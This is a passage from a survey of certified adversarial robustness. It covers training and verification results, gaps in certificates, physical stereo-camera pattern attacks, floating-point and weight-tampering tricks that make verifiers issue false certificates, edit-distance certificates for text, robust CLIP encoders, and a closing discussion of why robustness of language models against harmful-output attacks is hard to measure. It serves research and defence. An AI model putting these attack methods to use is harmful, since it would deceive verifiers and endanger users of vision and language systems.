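where α is now a weight between 0 and 1. Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds only for a small box around an adversarial example. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with a term that makes the network's output on the attacked image match an adversarially trained network's output on the clean image. These losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, but that doesn't weaken the certificates, because a verifier checks the finished network.

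The interval term needs very little weight. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried values of this weight, α, from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Lowering α raised clean accuracy. It also raised certified accuracy at first, but below a certain point certified accuracy collapsed.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table combines the comparison by Melis and colleagues with two networks from the 2026 competition.

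| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| MTL-IBP, competition networks, 2026 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| SortNet, 2022 | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

The best certified accuracy is 66.0% at 2/255 and 40.4% at 8/255. SortNet, which holds the record at 8/255, is not a ReLU network. Its design limits its Lipschitz constant to 1 when changes are measured in the ℓ∞ norm. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also treats Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders at 8/255.

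These figures are probably somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues point out that researchers commonly choose their training settings based on results on the test images. When they instead chose the settings using a fifth of the training images, every method did worse. They also found that earlier comparisons had tuned the original interval method poorly, and that at 8/255 later methods have improved on it only marginally.

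Computation limits verification at 2/255. For their MTL-IBP networks, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours of verification with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours, and the same settings still ranked highest. Verification of the competition networks also left many images undecided, timing out on 6.6% of test images for the network in the table and 14.3% for a wider version. The wider network has a lower certified accuracy, 60.3%, but its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the narrower one. The wider network may therefore be more robust but harder to verify.

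At a radius of 8/255, the verifier timed out on only 1.3% of images, so the competition network's true robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%. A perfect verifier would add at most 1.3 points to the network's certified accuracy, so any larger improvement has to come from training. The best adversarially trained network keeps 75.3% accuracy under attack at the same radius.

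## What a robustness certificate does not cover

A certificate shows that a model's answer is stable within a stated distance, but the answer may still be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the true class of each new input while the model is in use, and no current method comes close to doing this. Certified accuracy checks each prediction against the test image's label, but it applies the same label to every image within ε of the original. The model therefore gets credit for keeping its answer even when a permitted perturbation has changed the image's true class.

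### Perturbations that change the true class

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such perturbations on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 100 test digits, they searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it as a guide for altering the test digit within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new class.

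| Alteration | Digits that changed class for people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ∞ size 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ size 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ size 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ size 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| A few pixels changed by any amount, automated | 55% |

In the last row, the successful alterations changed an average of 26 of the 784 pixels.

The team tested the ℓ∞ alterations on a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. The network gave the original label for 96% of the automatically altered digits, but its labels matched people's for only 63% of them. For the digits altered by hand, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about as often as random guesses would. The proof of the 87% figure is correct, but it relies on the original labels, which no longer fit many of the altered digits.

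A network can be accurate on ordinary digits and still ignore changes this large. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so rounding each one at 0.5 undoes almost any change of up to 0.4, even if the change makes a person see a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues add that the tidy, centred digits of MNIST contain clues that have little to do with shape. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the class 8 fairly well, and a perturbation of 0.4 hardly affects it. A network can use such clues without losing any accuracy on the test set.

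### Why one radius cannot prevent both errors

Tramèr and colleagues call it excessive sensitivity when a model changes its answer although the true class is the same, and excessive invariance when it keeps its answer although the true class has changed. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. Shifting a 3 sideways by one pixel usually changes far more than 20 pixels, but the digit is still a 3. A model robust to only 19 changed pixels may misread the shifted digit, while a model robust to enough changes to cover the shift must also call the 5 a 3.

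A distance measure would solve this if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. The paper proves that finding such a measure is as hard as classification itself, because anyone who had one could classify perfectly by looking up the nearest labelled image.

The conflict also appeared in trained networks. Among digits that people assigned to a new class after perturbation at ε = 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label to 33%, and a network adversarially trained at that radius gave it to none. Agreement with people fell as the training radius grew, and even radii below 0.1 reduced it somewhat. Shifting and rotating the digits during adversarial training helped, but networks trained this way at large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

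MNIST is an extreme case, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was the only dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness at large radii. In tests by Bartoldson and colleagues, only about 7% of CIFAR-10 images lost their class at 8/255, and most certified radii for photographs are below 8/255. The problem would grow with larger radii, since earlier work that the paper cites found that perturbations of 25/255 reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. Some defences already aim at 32/255.

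### Rotations, patches and striped patterns

Many changes that do not affect the true class are very large in ℓ∞ or ℓ2 size. Moving a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every value by its full range. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels of an ImageNet photograph alters 7,500 values, about 5% of those in the image. If each changes by 0.5, the perturbation has an ℓ2 size of 43, whereas the largest radius in the ImageNet results for randomized smoothing was 3.

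*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, a September 2026 announcement from the University of Florida, describes a current example from research led by Sara Rampazzi. The research concerns stereo cameras, which many vehicles, drones and robots use to judge distance. A program finds the same point in the left and right pictures and measures the offset between its two positions. The distance to the object is the gap between the cameras times their focal length, divided by this offset.

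Repeated patterns make it hard to tell which points in the two images match. Suppose the cameras are 0.3 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A fence 10 metres away then has an offset of 30 pixels. If its stripes repeat every 10 pixels, the program may match a stripe with its neighbour and get an offset of 40 or 20 pixels, which puts the fence at 7.5 or 15 metres.

When Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of it to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and a small, well-placed pattern was enough to cause the error. Ordinary fences can also cause it. As a defence, the team changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repetition and avoid wrong matches,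 and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns.

Researchers had used repetition against stereo systems a year before the announcement called the vulnerability previously overlooked. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that repeated textures worked poorly as printed patches until regular gaps separated them into stripes. The striped patches also fooled the Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) identified repeated blocks as one of three features that make a patch effective, and tested such patches with cameras on a moving ground vehicle. In a simulation in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), a human figure covered in an adversarial texture blended into the background of the depth map.

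No certificate for small pixel changes would rule out these failures, because the patterns change many pixels by a large amount. The two pictures are also ambiguous in themselves, so a network that is stable under pixel changes of 8/255 could still match the wrong stripes.

### Training against several kinds of attack

Training a model on several kinds of perturbation can completely fail to make it robust to all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, using the two-class task of Tsipras and colleagues. In that task, an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.06 can reverse all 10,000 weak input values but not the single reliable one. An ℓ1 attacker whose changes can total 2 is able to turn the reliable value from +1 to −1, but hardly affects the sum of the weak values, which is about 300. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier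 is wrong at least half the time, so none does better than guessing.

They proved a similar conflict between robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations and robustness to small rotations or shifts, which can move the reliable value away from the position the classifier uses.

On CIFAR-10, a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy against them. Its accuracy fell to 8.7% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between such a perturbation and a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to three pixels. Training on whichever attack did more damage to each image raised accuracy to 65.7%, but an attacker who combined a weaker perturbation with a smaller rotation reduced it to 56.0%. A network can therefore withstand two attacks separately and still lose accuracy when they are combined.

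On MNIST, one network trained against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together kept only about 50% accuracy, although separate networks did well against each attack. Part of the reason was gradient masking. The network learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold, which works well against ℓ∞ perturbations. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacker can push a few black pixels past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD did not find these perturbations during training, although gradient-free attacks did find them. Adversarial training can thus cause gradient masking unintentionally. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) treats the difficulty as an optimisation problem and reports better results than earlier methods for several perturbations at once.

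However, nobody can train on attacks that don't exist yet. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) measures how well protection carries over to attacks the designer did not plan for. Its six test attacks include warping the picture and adding fog or snow, each adjusted to cause as many errors as possible. A score of 100 means a network is as accurate under an attack as one trained specifically against that attack. The table gives results for photographs from 100 ImageNet classes.

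| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Average score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Moderate ℓ∞ training tripled the score against unforeseen attacks. Increasing the radius further improved the ℓ∞ score for a while but made the network worse against all other attacks, so someone who looked only at ℓ∞ results would have chosen the wrong network. Training at a large ℓ2 radius transferred best to unforeseen attacks. The current version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, by Kaufmann and colleagues, introduces eighteen new attacks and again finds that the usual measures do not capture robustness to unforeseen attacks. It also reports that other training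 strategies protect against these attacks better than standard robustness methods do.

### Whether real attackers need small changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned whether robustness to small perturbations has much to do with security. They found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the video to avoid automatic detection, and their viewers tolerate the cropping. Spammers create images from scratch. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which works in any lighting and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

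Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model makes a mistake. Adversarial training often makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs. Crude changes also work well. When the team drew a randomly placed line across MNIST digits, they needed a median of six attempts to cause an error in the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ radius.

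According to the paper, the researchers who popularised norm limits in 2014 meant them as an easily measured toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder ones. One of those researchers, Ian Goodfellow, co-wrote the 2018 critique but disagreed with part of it. He argued that the right balance between clean and robust accuracy depends on how often an attacker is present. One defence in the paper was worth its loss of clean accuracy only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from the kind of attacker it was designed for. Goodfellow also thought that errors an attacker can reliably find matter more than their rarity suggests.

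*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defends small perturbations as a minimum test. It argues that a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks, though passing does not imply robustness to them. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

The defence is convincing when the attacker controls the image file, since anyone who can upload a cropped photograph can also change its pixels by one brightness step. It is weaker for physical attacks, because someone with a sticker cannot set every pixel the camera records. A network could therefore fail the small-perturbation test and still be hard to fool on the road. Robustness in an image classifier also does not help when a stop sign is lying on the ground. The results of Kang and colleagues give each side some support. Training on small perturbations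 helped against very different attacks, but the network with the best ℓ∞ score was far from the best overall.

### Proofs about exact numbers, programs with rounded ones

A certificate can also be wrong about the robustness it claims to prove, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers usually run networks with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Every operation may round its result, and the errors depend on the order of the operations, so the same network can give slightly different scores on different chips.

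Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find adversarial examples for images that a complete verifier had declared robust. They darkened each image until the verifier only just declared it robust, then had the verifier find the permitted perturbation that came closest to changing the class. To this they added random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, looking for one where rounding error changed the predicted class. They tested 64 images with five common ways of running the network and found an adversarial example in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest but least precise method of computing convolutions accounted for 32 of the 82.

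Loose bounds give incomplete verifiers some protection from rounding errors. CROWN could not certify any of the darkened MNIST images, so it produced no false certificates for them. But Jia and Rinard also built a network whose prediction depended on a unit that is always zero in exact arithmetic. CROWN proved that the unit was zero and certified the network, but when the network ran, rounding made the unit slightly positive for some inputs, which was enough to change the class. They warn that verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary does not guarantee robustness, because the network's builder can magnify the errors. It is safer to include rounding in the bounds or to restrict the network to coarse values on which rounding has no effect.

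### How a wrong Lipschitz constant inflates every radius

Programming mistakes can do more damage than rounding. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the reference program for GloRo, the training method that adds an extra class. They took an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% clean accuracy and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of its last layer. The two changes cancel, so the network and its true Lipschitz constant stay essentially the same. After enough repetitions, a bug made the program compute a tiny Lipschitz constant and report a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images the program certified.

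The certified radius is the margin divided by √2·L, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant, so an error in L affects every image. If L is 10 but the program computes 0.01, every radius is a thousand times too large. Overestimating L only makes the radii smaller than necessary. A separate rounding error made the program compute L = 0 for networks with very small weights, which certifies any radius. The program also certified every output whose scores were all equal, although the slightest change could then decide the class.

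Even without bugs, power iteration, the usual way of estimating a layer's spectral norm, can underestimate the norm and so overstate the model's certified robustness. For example, a matrix that multiplies one input coordinate by 3 and the other by 2 has a norm of 3. Starting from the vector (1, 1), power iteration gives 2.55, 2.86 and 2.97. It approaches 3 from below, so stopping early always gives a value that is too low. Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose and computes an upper bound from the sum of the squared entries. For the same matrix, the bounds are 3.61, 3.14 and 3.01, so stopping early is safe.

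The certifier is written in Dafny, a language that checks a program against a mathematical specification, and uses exact fractions throughout. On an MNIST network at radius 0.3, it certified 95.74% of test images, compared with 95.76% for the GloRo program. Certifying an image took about 8 milliseconds, but computing the constants for a CIFAR-10 network took hours.

### False certificates from a verified program

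The verified certifier still assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found certified inputs for all three of the earlier networks that could be misclassified after a perturbation within the certified radius, but only at radii between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. With 16-bit numbers, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the usual radii, a search among ordinary test images found no false certificates.

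That changed when Murray altered the weights to add a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtract the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But a 32-bit floating-point number close to a million can only be a multiple of 1/16, so adding a million to 0.3 and subtracting it again leaves 0.3125. The altered network kept 98.33% clean accuracy, and the verified program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. Murray refuted 24 of those certificates. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for the Fashion MNIST network and 370 for the CIFAR-10 network, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates. Rounding is therefore a minor concern at the usual radii when the network comes from a trusted source, but a serious one when the supplier of the weights has a reason to cheat.

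Rounding can move the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a larger L would not solve the problem. Murray therefore keeps the exact network's constant and separately bounds how far rounding can shift the scores anywhere within the radius. An image gets a certificate only if its margin covers both the change allowed by the constant and the shift from rounding. This method rejected every certificate he had refuted, took milliseconds per image and lowered certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. It covers fully connected networks with simple activations such as the ReLU. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the Python program that issues the certificates has not been proved correct.

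## Language models and models that take several kinds of input

The criteria covered so far assume that an attacker can change an input by an arbitrarily small amount, but the smallest possible change to text is inserting, deleting or replacing one character or word. Insertions and deletions also change the text's length, so subtracting one text from another doesn't give a meaningful measure of the perturbation.

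The usual substitute is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of characters or words needed to turn one text into another. The Hamming distance is simpler and counts only replacements.

Neither distance measures similarity in meaning. In "The film was good", replacing "film" with "movie" takes one word edit and barely changes the meaning, but inserting "not" also takes one and reverses it. "I enjoyed watching it" means nearly the same as the original but is four word edits away. A classifier that gives the original's positive label to every text within four edits, including this paraphrase, must also label "The film was not good" positive. Tramèr and colleagues found the same conflict on MNIST at large radii, but in short texts it can appear at a distance of one edit.

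Restricting the attacker to synonyms doesn't guarantee that the text keeps its meaning. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, give the example of a review that calls an airline's response to delayed flights "thoughtful". Replacing that word with "polite" can flip a language model's judgement of the review. They count the change as an error, but "polite" is weaker praise, and people could reasonably disagree about how much of the meaning is preserved.

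### Why standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

Most current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attention layer then replaces each token's numbers with a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights depend on dot products between tokens, so the input determines both the weights and the values being averaged.

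*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that a dot-product self-attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. An example with three tokens, whose values are 0, s and −s, shows why. Suppose the first token weights each token j in proportion to exp(x₁xⱼ), where xⱼ is the value of token j. Since x₁ = 0, all the weights are 1/3 and the first token's output, the weighted average of the values, is 0. Raising x₁ slightly moves weight from −s to s, which changes the output 2s²/3 + 1/3 times as fast as x₁. This rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and it grows without limit as s increases, so no finite constant can bound it for every s.

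Real inputs are bounded, because vocabularies are finite and pixel values don't exceed 1. Any such bound makes the Lipschitz constant finite, but Kim and colleagues stress that it may still be too large to be useful. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that if all tokens stay within a fixed distance of zero, the constant grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens. A certificate for a whole transformer would also need a bound on the inputs to every later layer, which depend on the weights of the layers before it.

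Kim and colleagues' replacement, L2 attention, computes attention weights from squared distances between tokens instead of dot products, and uses the same weight matrix for both tokens in a comparison. This gives a finite Lipschitz constant however large the input values are. Their bound on the constant still grows with text length. Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens raises it by 60% to 70% when changes are measured in the ℓ∞ norm and about fivefold in the ℓ2 norm.

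On a small next-character prediction task, L2 attention did about as well as standard attention. The best test loss was 1.008, compared with 1.017. Scaling every attention layer down to a constant of at most 1 raised the loss to 1.029 and required 16 layers instead of 8. Kim and colleagues used these layers to build invertible networks and make training more stable, but did not use them to certify anything.

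Brau and colleagues describe other replacements, one of which rescales the attention scores during training. Another, LipsFormer, replaces dot products with a scaled cosine similarity and also changes the normalisation layers, whose standard form can amplify small differences without limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

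The closest attempts concern images. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) reports the best certified robustness among transformer-based image classifiers. Its network is a Lipschitz-bounded version of ShiftViT, which shifts parts of the image where other vision transformers use attention. LipNeXt also uses shifts, so both designs get their certificates by avoiding attention rather than by limiting its sensitivity.

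### A Lipschitz bound for edits

A margin certificate works with any distance if we can bound how fast the scores change with it. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) derives such a bound for convolutional networks that read text one character at a time. If one edit can change the margin by at most G, a margin of M certifies M/G edits, rounded down. For example, with G = 1, a margin of 2.3 certifies two edits.

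G is the product of one factor per layer. The embedding layer's factor is the larger of the length of the longest character embedding, which limits the effect of an insertion or deletion, and the greatest distance between two embeddings, which limits the effect of a replacement. Each convolution's factor is the sum of the norms of its weight matrices, one for each position in its window, because an edited character passes through every position as the window slides along the text. During training, each layer's output is divided by its factor to keep G at or below 1.

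The table gives, for each task, the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. The fake-news figures come from only 50 articles.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1 edit | Under attack, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits | Under attack, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.8% | 38.8% | 62.2% | 13.9% | 46.5% |
| Sentiment of sentences (SST-2) | 69.7% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 1.8% | 26.1% |
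| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6% | 31.4% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 59.8% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 75.3% | 79.3% |

Because text is discrete, a computer can try every possible single edit. An AG-News text has up to 85,686 of them. Trying them all gave an exact robust accuracy of 62.1%, about 23 percentage points above the accuracy the certificate guaranteed. The exhaustive check took 29 seconds per text, while the certificate took about a hundredth of a second. With two edits there can be billions of variants, so only the certificate is practical.

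Limiting G greatly reduces clean accuracy. On SST-2, the same kind of network reached 86% to 89% on held-out sentences without the limit, but G was then between 129 and 2,850 and nothing could be certified. With the limit, accuracy was 63% to 67%, not far above the 56% from giving every sentence the same label.

Attention and the tokenizer, the program that groups characters into tokens, both make the method difficult to extend to transformers. Changing a single character can change how the tokenizer groups the characters around it, and nobody has a Lipschitz bound for that step.

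### Deleting words at random

Randomized smoothing avoids both obstacles because it treats the model as a black box. Gaussian noise can't be added to words, but words can be deleted at random. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced this form of smoothing, and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to text classification with any number of classes. The method deletes each word with a fixed probability p, classifies what remains, and takes a majority vote over many such copies.

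If an attacker edits r words, a share pʳ of the copies omit all the edited words and so are the same with or without the attack. The attack can therefore lower the leading class's vote share by at most 1 − pʳ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount. The prediction is safe if the original lead exceeds 2(1 − pʳ).

With a deletion rate of p = 0.9 and vote shares of 99% and 1%, the lead is 0.98. Six edits can reduce it by at most 0.94 and seven by at most 1.04, so the certificate covers six edits. Even a unanimous vote certifies no more than six at this deletion rate. Raising p to 0.95 increases the limit to 13, but the classifier receives only one word in twenty.

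The table compares CERT-ED with RanMASK, an earlier method that replaces random words with a blank marker. Both use RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019, as the base classifier.

| Task | Average words | Clean, no smoothing | Clean, masking | Median edits, masking | Clean, deletion | Median edits, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 94.8% | 93.9% | 2 | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9% | 2 | 88.3% | 2 |
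| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6 | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 6 | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2% | 90.1% | 7 | 92.1% | 8 |

Certificates for the same number of edits can protect against different attacks. RanMASK's certificate covers only word replacements, so it no longer applies if an attacker inserts even one word. CERT-ED's certificate also covers insertions and deletions.

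Film reviews and spam messages are about equally long, but the certificates for spam cover three times as many edits. This is probably because signs of spam are spread over the whole message, whereas a review's verdict may depend on a few words that are missing from nine in ten copies. Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction between sentiment and fake news. They also point out that a few edits can change what a text means, in which case the certified answer is wrong.

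Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short texts and still be recognisable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with the length of the text. This requires a new proof because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the rate. A version that tunes the rate separately for different lengths raised the mean number of certified edits for spam from 5.0 to 12.4, while clean accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.9%. For unreliable news, the mean rose from 4.9 to 10.7 and clean accuracy fell from 98.2% to 95.1%.

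The gains elsewhere were small. On IMDB, the mean rose from 2.4 to 2.9 with the best version. On five-class Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, the mean rose from 0.75 to 0.99, and clean accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 69.3% for the unsmoothed model.

AdaptDel's main result is that its certificates cover up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts. That corresponds to only about five more word edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by millions. The certificates hold with 95% confidence, whereas image smoothing usually uses 99.9%.

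Wang and colleagues adapt masking to large language models used as classifiers. A language model first reduces the text to its most informative words. The method then makes copies with some of these words masked, fills the gaps with synonyms and discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the main group. This keeps the copies readable, which makes the votes more decisive.

It also weakens the guarantee. The certified number of edits applies to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the original, and one edit there could change which words the model keeps. A synonym of an edited word also still depends on the edit, whereas a blank would hide the edited word completely, so the usual argument that some copies stay the same no longer applies directly.

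### Images as a second way in

Many language models also accept images, so attackers can again use continuous perturbations. The attacks and defences for image classifiers therefore apply to these models too, although the output may be a caption or an answer instead of a class.

Several open models of this kind, including LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, use CLIP's image encoder. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a picture and its description get similar embeddings. It can classify an image without further training by picking the class whose description has the embedding most similar to the image's. Because many systems share this encoder, making it robust could protect all of them.

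TeCoA, an early method, continues CLIP's training on perturbed ImageNet photographs and rewards the image encoder for matching each photograph to the description of its class. This ties the encoder to ImageNet's labels. *Robust CLIP* (2024) removes the labels. Its method, FARE, adjusts the image encoder φ to minimise

average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

where φ₀ is the original encoder. This is the min-max criterion of adversarial training with a different loss. The target for a perturbed image is the embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean one, so the language model still receives the kind of input it was trained on and can stay as it is. The paper trained encoders at radii of 2/255 and 4/255. In its demonstration, LLaVA with the 4/255 encoder withstood the attack and still gave high-quality output.

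*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) brings text back into the training, guiding the perturbations with descriptions more detailed than class names, and reports better robustness on classification tasks the encoder was not specifically trained for. Like all adversarial training, these methods give no certificate of robustness. They also protect only the image input, so an attacker who can edit the accompanying text can still attack through it.

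### Whether robustness of language models can be measured

Edit certificates and robust encoders address well-defined problems, with a fixed set of classes or a fixed radius. Most recent work on language models instead examines whether an attacker can make a general-purpose model produce harmful output. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that this makes problems harder to define, solve and evaluate than they were for image classifiers.

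Whether a paragraph is harmful is partly a matter of judgement, unlike whether a classifier's label is wrong. It is also unclear what an attacker should be allowed to do. An attack on an image classifier has to keep the picture close to the original, since replacing a cat with a dog would change the correct label. If a model should never produce certain output, there is no original input to stay close to, so the attacker may use any input. Some threat models even let the attacker alter the model's parameters.

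This undermines the methods that worked for images. Adversarial training requires an automatic search for bad inputs, and a certificate requires a bounded set of inputs to cover. Automated attacks on image classifiers outperform people, but Rando and colleagues report that people still find worse failures in language models than automated searches do, partly because gradients are less useful for discrete text. Developers therefore train defences mostly on known attacks.

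Evaluations usually use another language model as the judge. Such judges are less reliable than people, may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and can be fooled too. A defence that filters output with a model similar to the judge will score well even when both models are wrong. Testers must also check that the defended model is still useful, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score. Companies update their models without notice, so others often can't repeat a test.

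Rando and colleagues answer several objections. They partly accept the objection that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones. Another objection is that blocking a kind of output everywhere should be easier than classifying every image correctly. They reply that the same harmful knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard even to state what the model must never write. A third objection is that several layers of safeguards may be enough. They respond that layers protect users but make rigorous testing harder.

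The most direct disagreement is over whether there has been progress. Rando and colleagues cite OpenAI publications in which newer models are harder to attack than older ones, and accept that this may be true in general for typical attacks. But they see barely any improvement in the worst case, and deployed models remain open to adversarial inputs. The paper's title is stronger than its argument, which is mainly that nobody can measure the worst case well.

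The comparison with images supports that narrower claim. Because the perturbation radius and the test images have stayed the same since 2017, people can agree that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen. Rando and colleagues recommend similarly formal sub-problems for language models when the aim is scientific understanding. Certifying text classifiers against edits is one such problem, though proving that a spam filter withstands six edits doesn't guarantee anything about what a chatbot will write.
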